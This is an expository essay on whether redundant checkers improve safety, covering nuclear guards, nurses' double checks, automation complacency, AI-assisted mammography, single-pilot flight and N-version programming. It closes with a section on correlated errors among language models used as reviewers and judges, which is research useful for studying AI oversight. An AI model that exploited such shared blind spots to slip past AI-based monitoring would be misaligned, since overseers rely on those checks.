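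Adding checkers doesn't necessarily help. More than 100 people had reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft before it crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that the reviewers missed the error partly because there were so many of them. This is only a guess. They may all have relied on the same drawings, and perhaps few of them looked at the switches.

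### How much shirking is too much?

Sagan used a simple model to show how shirking could cancel the benefit of extra guards. If each guard has a probability *e* of stopping an attack, and any one of them is enough, then

probability that *n* guards stop the attack = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

In Sagan's example, a single guard stops 75 percent of attacks. If guards had no effect on each other, two would stop 94 percent and three would stop 98 percent. Sagan assumed instead that each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 60 percent effective each and together stop 84 percent of attacks. Adding a third lowers the total slightly. With six, each guard's effectiveness falls to zero and they stop no attacks.

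Bunn found this implausible because many sites employ far more than six guards, and the people who run them evidently don't think the guards are useless. He tried three other assumptions. In the first two, each added guard reduces everyone's effectiveness, by 15 percent in one case and 5 percent in the other. In the third, a guard alone at a large site is 10 percent effective, and each added guard makes everyone a fifth more effective until there are ten, after which effectiveness slowly declines.

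| Guards | Everyone loses 15 points (Sagan) | Everyone keeps 85% | Everyone keeps 95% | Everyone gains a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 86.9% | 91.7% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 83.4% | 90.4% | 96.6% | 37.3% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 91.5% | 98.4% | 53.2% |
| 5 | 55.6% | 91.7% | 99.1% | 68.7% |
| 6 | 0% | 91.2% | 99.5% | 82.0% |
| 10 | 0% | 85.2% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The best number of guards is two, five, or more than ten, depending on the column. Bunn considered the 85 percent version more plausible than Sagan's because effectiveness declines slowly after its peak instead of collapsing, but this holds only for small forces. On the same assumption, fourteen guards would do slightly worse than one, and thirty would stop only 18 percent of attacks, so Bunn's objection to Sagan's model also applies to this one when the force is larger.

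The formula also gives a break-even point. Leaving aside cost, a second guard is worth having as long as each guard's effectiveness stays above 1 − √(1 − *e*), where *e* is the effectiveness of one guard working alone. If a lone guard stops 75 percent of attacks, the threshold is 50 percent, so the pair does worse than one guard only if each loses more than a third of their effectiveness. If a lone guard stops 90 percent, the threshold is 68 percent, a loss of about a quarter. The more effective a guard is alone, the less shirking it takes to cancel the benefit of adding a second.

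George Apostolakis, an engineer who also replied to Sagan, doubted that adding guards counts as redundancy, because one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* summarizes this objection, which is a good one. The formula fits the job of noticing an intruder, since any guard who sees one can raise the alarm, but it doesn't fit a gunfight with five attackers, which one guard will probably lose. In the gunfight, extra guards add capacity, as the armored divisions of the Second World War did.

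### Sharing out the same amount of care

Sagan and Bunn simply chose how much their guards would shirk. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, tried to derive it from self-interest. In Cheng's model, *n* people watch for the same error, and if they all miss it, all of them suffer a punishment *B*. Watching carefully takes effort. If an error occurs with probability *q*, and each person misses it with probability *m*, then each person's expected loss is

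*q* × *m*ⁿ × *B* + *c*(*m*)

where *c*(*m*) is the cost of the effort needed to keep one's own miss rate down to *m*. Each person chooses only his own *m* and takes the others' as given. Cheng proves that everyone becomes less careful as the team grows, because the others are more likely to catch the error anyway. The team as a whole may become more or less reliable, depending on how the cost of care rises.

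Suppose that halving a checker's miss rate always takes one unit of effort, and that a checker working alone thinks four units worthwhile. He misses one error in sixteen. Two checkers would each put in two units and miss one error in four, so together they would still miss one in sixteen. Four checkers would each put in one unit and miss half the errors, with the same combined result. A larger team divides the same total effort among more people.

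If each further halving of a member's chance of failure is harder than the last, the larger team does better, because each member can do the easy part of the job. But if most of the effort goes into getting started, such as walking out to a distant fence, the larger team does worse. This is why the two inspectors who could either search thoroughly or not at all were less reliable than one. The model also leaves out pride and loyalty, and assumes managers punish everyone equally. A guard has more reason to stay awake if his supervisor can tell that he was the one who fell asleep.

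### Taking more risks because there is a backup

The analysis so far has assumed that the danger stays the same when the number of guards changes. In Sagan's third mechanism, overcompensation, people accept more danger because they have a safeguard. He cites research showing that child-proof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

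Sagan also interprets the Challenger launch this way. He points out that Morton Thiokol's four senior managers stopped supporting a delay after a NASA official reminded them of the second O-ring. One of them later explained that they had accepted the first ring might be slow to seal, but thought "the secondary O-ring would seat".

Others blame pressure to launch, and some, including the sociologist Diane Vaughan, blame NASA for gradually coming to treat known flaws as normal. Sagan thinks these accounts don't explain why the managers did not insist on more time or more data. But they are compatible with his. Managers under pressure to launch have a good reason to find a second O-ring reassuring, and nobody can know what they would have decided if the joint had only one.

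Overcompensation makes people worse off only if the added risk outweighs the protection. If extra guards halve the chance of a theft at each building, thefts would increase only if the manager more than doubled the number of buildings. But when a backup gives no protection, like the second O-ring in the cold, any extra risk people take because of it leaves them worse off.

### Numbers, nerve and hurried hiring

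Bunn also gave reasons why each guard might become *more* effective as a force grows. Guards at some American nuclear plants told the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, that terrorists would hopelessly outgun them and that they and their colleagues would probably run away. A force that believes it can win is more likely to stay and fight, so adding guards could make a nearly useless force effective.

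He also objected to measuring effectiveness without saying who is attacking. A force that reliably beats three attackers may have no chance against ten. American regulators therefore specify a "design basis threat", the number and kind of attackers that a site must be able to defeat. They raised it for power plants in 2003, reportedly to a level still far below the September 11 attacks, which were carried out by four teams of four or five men. If the reports were right, an extra guard who added little against the official threat might have mattered a lot against a larger one.

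Bunn added some dangers that Sagan did not mention. Managers who need more guards quickly may make the existing ones work longer hours, and tired guards are less alert. They may also cut training and background checks, which makes it easier for an insider to get in, or hold down pay to cover the cost. Interviews with guards gave some evidence that all of this happened at certain plants after 2001. A plant could avoid most of these problems by expanding slowly and paying for it properly.

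Carroll's *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (2004) distinguishes the logic of designing a system from that of operating it. According to Ghaffarzadegan's summary, Carroll thought the most important effect of redundancy was that it makes people feel safe. A designer can count two locked doors as two barriers, but Norman observes that the most dedicated workers will prop a locked door open if it slows their work. The plans still show two barriers, so everyone who reads them feels safer than they are. Adding a third locked door might not help, because staff might prop that open too.

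### What a simulation can show

Real data on guards were hard to get, so Ghaffarzadegan built a computer model of Sagan's three mechanisms and published the results in 2008. In an earlier version of the model, ten guards are needed and there are only eight. Administrators notice the shortfall after a delay and keep hiring guards as long as security seems too low.

The simulation supported Sagan's argument about traitors. As the force grew beyond the managers' ability to supervise it, infiltrators got in and security fell. The administrators responded by hiring more guards, which made the infiltration worse, and they stopped only when they reached the limit of their budget. When managers expanded supervision along with the force, security recovered.

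However, this result depends heavily on Ghaffarzadegan's numbers. If the force grows from ten guards to twelve while supervision stays the same, each guard's chance of being an infiltrator rises twentyfold, from 0.05 to 1 percent. The expected number of infiltrators is then only 0.12, but that is enough to eventually more than double the attackers' strength. With assumptions this strong, it is unsurprising that the policy backfired.

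Shirking alone wasted money but did not stop the administrators from reaching their goal. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that a guard's effectiveness would never fall below 55 percent, however many colleagues he had, so hiring enough guards would always work eventually. But by the model's figures, twelve guards would be weaker than ten, and it would take about eighteen to make up for the shirking. Sagan had let effectiveness fall to zero, so in his model no number of guards would have been enough. Ghaffarzadegan counts shirking as a partial confirmation of Sagan because it made the infiltrator problem worse.

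The hypothesis that overcompensation would backfire by itself was the only one the simulation did not support. Administrators who felt safe opened more risky facilities, but they used them less when security fell. Over several years, this kept the safety margin so thin that infiltration could easily upset the system. Weaker terrorists only delayed the crisis, because the administrators expanded until the guards were stretched again.

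### The curve nobody had measured

The simulation could not settle the dispute, because Ghaffarzadegan, like Sagan and Bunn, had to guess how guards' effectiveness changes with their number. Bunn wrote that no public data existed on this, and that the answer probably varied between sites and countries. Psychologists had measured shirking in laboratories, but their volunteers, unlike armed guards, did not risk death if they failed. The software that American officials used to plan security predicted the outcomes of gunfights from past battles between small military units. It predicted that more guards would be better, but its designers had not set out to include shirking.

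Bunn proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already had to undergo, in which both sides carry equipment similar to laser tag. Researchers could vary the number of defenders to learn how well forces of different sizes fight. He wanted independent teams to design the tests, because guards were unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirked.

Such tests would measure fighting ability much better than vigilance. The guards know when a test is happening, so they are likely to be alert, and Bunn accepted that the artificial conditions would reduce shirking. A surprise mock attack would be more realistic, but it could get somebody killed if armed guards thought it was real. Researchers could more safely leave a gate unlocked or a suspicious package by a fence and measure how long guard forces of different sizes took to notice.

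In a talk transcribed by Stanford's center for international security (CISAC, 2017), Sagan recalled that the exchange had made him and Bunn realize how little good empirical work existed on insider threats. They later produced a book on the subject. Its case histories can show how an insider got past a site's defenses, but not how many guards the site should have had.

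## Do two checkers catch more than one, and can a machine be the second?

Nobody had measured how hard armed guards work when they have colleagues, but psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have measured this for people monitoring a machine that almost never fails. Chemical plants and power stations often assign two people to this job because one person's attention drifts. If Sagan was right about shirking, each of them will watch less carefully than someone working alone.

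### Two people watching one machine

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, put 36 people, all but one of them students, in a simulated control room. Each had to order chemicals, which took mental arithmetic, and change coolant by opening and closing valves in the right sequence. Each also had to check an automatic system that ran the plant's reaction chambers. The system might report that a chamber was too hot and propose to cool it. To verify this, the participant had to click on two readings, and had five seconds to start before the chamber disappeared from the screen.

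Eighteen people did everything alone. The other eighteen ordered chemicals and changed coolant alone but shared the checking with a partner behind a partition, whom they were not allowed to talk to. The experimenters told the second group only the team's result would count.

In 48 minutes the system made 144 diagnoses, all of them correct. People working alone fully checked 112 on average, and people with a partner 85. The gap widened with time, as people working alone checked slightly more and people with a partner slightly less. Yet the two groups reported about the same level of motivation.

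Together, the two members of a pair checked 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than the 112 checked by a person working alone. Cymek and colleagues conclude that shirking cancelled the benefit of the second person. That conclusion is a little strong, because an experiment with only nine pairs could easily have missed a real benefit. But the pairs certainly checked fewer diagnoses than they could have. If both partners had checked as often as the people working alone, and each had chosen independently which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 137. By this estimate, shirking removed about half of what a second person should have added.

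In two further experiments, Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, counted how many of the automatic system's failures people found. People who shared the job and expected only the team's performance to matter individually found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. Partners who expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment checked about as carefully as people working alone, and together they did better than one person.

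If a lone checker catches 90 percent of failures, a second adds almost nothing when sharing the job makes each of them a quarter less effective. The same loss matters less in harder jobs. Two people who would each catch half the failures alone, and 37.5 percent when sharing, would together catch 61 percent if their misses were independent.

To remedy this, Cymek only had to tell people that someone would look at their own results. Everyone in the pairs knew they had a partner, but they slackened only when nobody would know who had done the work. Whether the remedy would last is less certain, because the volunteers worked for a short time and expected feedback once, while an operator in a real plant may go for months without a failure to be judged on.

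Checkers often work one after the other, as the pharmacist and the nurse do. *Lean back or lean in* (2023) describes an experiment, published by Cymek and Manzey in 2022, in which two people checked the quality of chemical products in turn. The second checkers could see how well the first one was doing. When they learned that the first checker hardly ever made a mistake, they checked less and less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone.

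Their behavior was not unreasonable. If the first checker catches 99 of every 100 defects, the second spends nearly all her time checking work that has no defects left. But she is employed only to catch the one the first checker misses.

### Two nurses and a syringe

Double-checking medicines in hospitals has had disappointing results. The introduction to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. At that rate, a hospital needs nearly 1,200 second checks to prevent one error, and the researchers doubted that the difference mattered to patients.

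Koyama and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 hospital studies, three of them good quality. One of those three linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 looked at whether double checks reduced harm to patients.

One explanation is that nurses seldom check independently. In 2016, observers followed nurses through nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney, where the rules required two nurses to check most medicines without prompting each other. The observers saw 3,563 doses that fell under the rule, and nurses followed it for 36 of them. For more than nine doses in ten, one nurse told the other something about what she should find, which is the mistake ISMP warns against. These checks took the second nurse about six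 minutes each and made no measurable difference. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. (The count included minor departures from instructions, so most errors were not dangerous.)

For other medicines, the same hospital let nurses decide whether to ask a colleague to check. They asked about a quarter of the time, and on those doses they made 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 when they worked alone. Perhaps a nurse asks for help when she is unsure, which gives her colleague a reason to check carefully. The air traffic controllers who gather behind a busy colleague have a similar reason. But careful nurses may also both ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes, and an observational study can't fully separate these explanations.

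Experiments with planted errors avoid this problem. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) found that double checks helped in a simulated emergency, though many errors still went unnoticed. Seven of 21 pairs who double-checked found the planted errors, compared with two of 22 in the single-check group.

A larger simulation, published in March 2026, tested truly independent checks. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines, sometimes with a single check and sometimes with two nurses checking separately. The table compares the results with those of the 2016 experiment in Berlin. The last column gives the share that two people would cover if each did as well as one person alone and their misses were independent.

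| | One person | Two people | Two people, by the multiplication rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students checking a machine's diagnoses | 78.0% | 86.8% | 95.1% |
| All nurses, finding planted errors | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Nurses with under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced nurses | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Overall, the nurses got about half the benefit that the multiplication rule predicts, as the students did. The experienced nurses got most of it, and the newer ones got none. The newer nurses also found many more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, so they seem to have relied on the second checker. Shirking may not explain the whole shortfall, because some errors are hard to see and will get past two careful people. The independent checks also took nearly five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

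Checking separately seems to help outside hospitals too. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to look for misrouted trains. Pairs who checked separately were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Since everyone worked in pairs, the experiment can't show whether either arrangement was better than one person.

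Two people can also discuss a step without noticing the error in it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that reached the simulated patient although nurses could still have caught them at the double check. In 14 of them, the nurses' check had covered the step that was wrong.

Nurses sometimes skip required double checks. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, a belief that the medicine was low-risk, and the lack of a second nurse. A ward with no slack may therefore require two checks but get only one. Reminders, feedback and barcode records seemed to make nurses comply more often, though few studies had tested this well. Zhao and colleagues would require double checks only where the risk is higher and provide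 enough staff to do them. This seems sensible, since a rule that covers almost every dose takes time nurses need to check the dangerous ones properly. At the Sydney hospital, the required checks took about 133 hours of nurses' time a day.

### Following a robot

A machine could do the second check without taking a nurse away from another patient, and neither fatigue nor a doctor's seniority would affect its check. But the person working with it may come to trust it and check less, which psychologists call complacency. The Berlin group tested this with Panda, an industrial robot arm.

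The 42 participants in *Lean back or lean in* looked for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where people looked and for how long. Half the participants worked alone. The others received boards with defects already marked, supposedly by a robot called Panda, and had to find any it had missed. The experimenters had simulated Panda's inspection and placed the marks themselves. They marked every defect correctly in the first three-quarters of the experiment and then left out five.

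On average, people working alone found 4.2 of these five defects and people following the robot found 3.3. The two groups uncovered about the same area of each board and spent about the same time on it, so a supervisor watching their screens would have noticed nothing wrong. They also said they had tried equally hard. The researchers suspect that people following the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered. Earlier studies found something similar in airline pilots, who looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong.

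The evidence is fairly thin. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which the researchers could justify because they had predicted its direction. An earlier experiment, in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls alongside a robot or a person, found no difference in performance.

Even if the effect is real, the robot was still worth having. It marked 19 of the 24 defects in the last quarter of the experiment. A person who kept those marks and found 3.3 of the other five ended up with about 22, compared with about 19 for people working alone. Complacency would then account for roughly one missed defect, while the robot's marks added about four.

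The result would have been different with a worse robot, or with one that missed the most dangerous defects. It also depended on people and the robot missing different defects, and two AI models may miss the same ones.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

A wrong suggestion from a machine can do more damage than no suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten cases, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones.

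An error rate of 12 in 40 is much higher than the rate in real systems, and no patient depended on the answers. People may also be no more easily misled by machines than by each other. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

Radiologists can also be misled when the machine fails to mark a cancer. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71 percent without it and 39 percent with it. The missing mark seems to have reassured them, much as a missing mark from Panda reassured the inspectors.

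This effect is large, but it applies only to the cancers that the AI misses. If the AI misses one cancer in ten, a loss of 32 percentage points on those lowers overall sensitivity by about three points. The radiologists would make up for this if the AI raised their sensitivity to the other cancers by four points. Reader experiments with an artificial number of AI errors can't show whether the AI helps or harms detection overall, because that depends on how often it errs in ordinary use.

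### One radiologist instead of two

Swedish breast-screening programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

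The AI gave each examination a risk score from one to ten. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored ten, and one read each of the others. The radiologists could see the scores, and for the riskier examinations the AI also marked suspicious areas. According to Healthcare in Europe, the researchers thought that fewer human readers might find fewer cancers, so they decided in advance to regard AI-supported reading as safe only if it found more than three cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the program's usual five.

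The trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading. The interim results had already shown a 44 percent cut in the radiologists' reading workload, from two readings per woman to slightly more than one, so roughly nine women in ten had a single human reader.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
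| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They are the best available measure of what the readers missed. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20 percent, which the researchers had set as the threshold for a serious one, and the data are compatible with a change between a 35 percent fall and an 18 percent rise.

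AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000, or about 0.6 at the optimistic end of the range. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The improvement in sensitivity was for invasive cancers, not for those still confined to where they began, which makes it less likely that most of the extra cancers were harmless. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths nor unnecessary diagnoses.

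Even on a cautious interpretation, one radiologist with AI did at least as well as two without it. This is surprising given the experiments on complacency, because the radiologists saw the AI's result before giving their own. The AI probably found enough cancers that people would have missed to outweigh those it led them to overlook. The program also used the AI to assign a second radiologist to the women most likely to need one. The trial can't separate the benefit of this routing from the benefit of showing radiologists the AI's marks.

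Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's results from the radiologists, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. An examination that the AI scored above a set level went to a conference for discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist and the AI together found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists. The AI alone found 2 percent fewer, which the researchers still counted as no worse than two radiologists. So AI has worked as a second reader both when radiologists could see its results and when they could not, though nobody has compared the two directly.

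### When the person gets worse or the machine was never good

Mammography may be unusually well suited to pairing a human with a machine, because the radiologist can look at any spot the AI marks. A written diagnosis is harder to check, because the doctor has to go through most of the reasoning again. In a trial with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, physicians scored 76 percent on difficult cases with the model's help and 74 percent without it. The model alone scored 92 percent. Its advice was usually better than the physicians' own judgment, but they could not tell when to take it. Current models are much stronger, but that doesn't by itself solve this problem.

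People may also lose the skill that makes them useful as a backup. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who looked for precancerous growths in the bowel. They found at least one growth in 28 percent of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22 percent of the examinations they did without it afterward. The patients may have differed between the two periods, which lasted only three months each. But if the decline is real, a hospital that plans to rely on its doctors when the AI fails has a weaker backup than it expects.

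Sometimes the machine works poorly from the start and nobody notices. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a program to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the cases, and about 88 percent of its alarms were false. Each doctor had seen too few patients and alarms to notice how often the program was wrong.

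### One pilot during the cruise

Airlines would also like to replace a second expert with a machine for part of the work. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that two can always be at the controls while others rest. Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, with both at the controls for the landing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of this, which it calls extended minimum-crew operations. The researchers reported in 2025 that they could not sufficiently demonstrate that it would be as safe as flying with two pilots in today's cockpits.

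They worried that a lone pilot might fall ill, doze off or need the toilet, that nobody would be there to notice her mistakes, and that a colleague who had just woken up might take many minutes to think clearly. Only the unnoticed mistakes are a problem of checking. The second pilot is also there to take over from the first, and must be able to do so immediately, whereas a mammogram can wait until tomorrow if the radiologist is ill.

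In February 2024 a Lufthansa copilot lost consciousness over Spain while the captain was in the toilet. The autopilot flew the plane, with about 200 people aboard, for some ten minutes before the captain got back in. Automation can thus keep a plane flying safely without a pilot for a while, as long as nothing else goes wrong. It gave no protection in 2015, when a Germanwings copilot locked out his captain and set the autopilot to descend into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard.

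The European researchers did not show that flying with one pilot would cause more crashes, and it would be very hard to show this either way. If airliners with two pilots have a fatal accident once in five million flights, an airline would need about 15 million flights without such an accident to be 95 percent sure that one pilot was no worse. The Swedish radiologists could count hundreds of cancers in a trial that enrolled women for twenty months, and they could have stopped if they found too few. Aviation regulators have to rely on judgment, simulators and lists of hazards, so it is reasonable for them to ask for more proof before removing a person.

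### One controller for two jobs

The tower at Reagan National Airport was already saving on staff in this way on the evening of the January 2025 collision, when one controller handled both helicopters and airliners. A year later, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, mainly blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for placing a helicopter route so close to the path of landing aircraft and failing to act on warnings. It also blamed the system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

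The board also listed the combined position among the causes. It found that the workload made the tower team lose track of the situation, so nobody adequately warned the two crews. Colleagues with their own work to do can serve as backups only if they are following the same aircraft, and the other people in the tower that night, including a supervisor, did not make up for the missing helicopter controller.

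Two automatic systems also detected the danger, but neither could make the pilots turn. About twenty seconds before the collision, an alarm was sounding in the tower as the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet. The crew had already said that they could and had taken responsibility for avoiding it, though they may have been looking at a different aircraft. The jet's own system warned its pilots of nearby traffic but did not tell them to climb or descend, because it is designed not to give those instructions close to the ground.

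The investigators also found records of more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile and 400 feet of each other near the airport. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Close calls, unlike crashes, are common enough to count, so someone could have used these records to ask whether it was safe to merge the two positions, or to keep the route at all. The Swedish researchers had decided in advance what number would worry them, whereas the FAA did not act on the numbers it had.

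### What made a second checker worth having

Individual accountability has the clearest experimental support. In Cymek's experiments, pairs benefited from having a second member only when each member expected to hear how they had done individually. Accountability is also easy to provide, because recording who checked what takes little effort. But the record has to show what people found, because the inspectors who followed the robot could have produced perfect records of where they had looked.

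Blind judgment seems to help when both checkers are people. The rail experiment supported it, and Cymek and Manzey's second checkers slackened after seeing how rarely the first one erred. It also helped the experienced nurses, but on its own it did not help the newer ones. The choice is less obvious when one checker is a machine, because hiding the AI's marks would protect a radiologist from false reassurance but also deprive her of help in finding small cancers. She could read the image first and see the marks afterward, which would take longer but keep some of both benefits.

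Frequent feedback plausibly helps, but this is less well tested. Cymek's pairs improved because they expected feedback, before they had received any. Feedback is also scarce in the jobs where a lapse does the most harm, because serious errors are rare and a checker who misses one may never hear of it.

Measuring outcomes shows whether a second checker is worth the money, though it doesn't make anyone more careful. The Swedish program could safely cut its human readings by almost half because it counted the cancers it missed. Most hospitals that require double checks have no comparable figure. Enterprise's crew had none either, because it kept no log of the settings its listeners had corrected.

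Airport security has a partial solution to the problem of rare events. Software occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a harmless bag, and the screener then learns whether he spotted it. This gives each screener regular feedback and an individual score, and managers could use the same images to test whether two screeners catch more weapons than one does. However, screeners may learn to recognize the fake weapons, and the method works best where a planted error can do no harm if everyone misses it. A hospital, for example, could not safely put a wrong dose in a real patient's syringe.

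## Do several AI reviewers count as independent checks?

A software company, unlike a hospital, can plant mistakes in a copy of its work without endangering anyone. It can also add a reviewer in seconds by starting another copy of an AI model. The second reviewer makes the work safer only if it catches mistakes the first one misses. Engineers had the same problem with ordinary software long before AI reviewers existed.

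On the Ariane 5 rocket, one guidance computer was in use and an identical one ran on standby. Both shut down when a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed grew too large for their software. The standby failed first, about 37 seconds into the flight sequence. The active computer failed about a twentieth of a second later and sent an error report, which the rocket's main computer read as flight data. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's statement on the inquiry, reports that the rocket veered off course at about 3,700 meters, broke up and exploded. Almost the same software had worked on Ariane 4, which picked up horizontal speed more slowly. The standby could have covered for a chip that failed at random, but not for a mistake in the program that both computers ran.

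### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

An obvious remedy is to have different people write each program. In N-version programming, which computer scientists proposed in 1978, several programmers work separately from the same specification, and the system takes the majority's answer. In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs really fail independently. (This is the same Nancy Leveson who later criticized Perrow.)

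Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to fire at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if they had failed independently.

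About half the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the programs had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end. More than one student forgot one of these cases. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up at both universities, so the students had probably not copied from each other. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that testing removes the mistakes only one person makes and leaves the ones many people make.

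Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The method was long rare outside safety-critical systems because writing a program several times was expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started trying it again now that AI writes programs cheaply.

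Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those pairs the programs came from different agent systems. Many of the programs made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

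Even so, taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The gain is real but slightly overstated, because one very unreliable program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for one program would have been about 173. Majority voting easily overrides one bad program, but not a mistake that two of the three share.

### What correlation does to a second check

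Suppose two checkers each miss an error with probability *p*. The correlation between their misses, *r*, is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checkers always miss the same errors. Then

probability that both miss = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the multiplication rule, and the second is what similarity adds to it. If each checker misses one error in ten, the results are:

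| Correlation | Both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The last column equals (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). With a correlation of 0.5, the second checker catches at most half of what the first misses, however accurate both are.

Adding copies beyond the second hardly helps. A correlation of 0.5 could arise because 5.26 percent of errors are of a kind that no copy notices, while each copy misses 5 percent of the others by chance. One reviewer then misses 10 percent of all errors, two miss 5.5 percent, three miss 5.28 percent, and a hundred miss 5.26 percent. As with Jones's backups, adding copies can't reduce the failures that all of them share.

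### How often AI models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of language models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have given 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

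Some of this agreement has causes other than similarity among the models. Many questions have one tempting wrong answer that would also attract people, and sometimes the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models picked the same "wrong" option, and flaws in the test caused at least some of that agreement.

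Two very accurate models will also agree most of the time because both are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a measure of similarity that subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. It too finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

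Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on what this costs. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r*,

number of independent judges they are worth = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if they had been independent. The answer counted as right was whatever most of 100 people had said, so some of the errors may have been defensible. But on a second task, picking the better of two responses, the nine judges were equivalent to only two independent ones.

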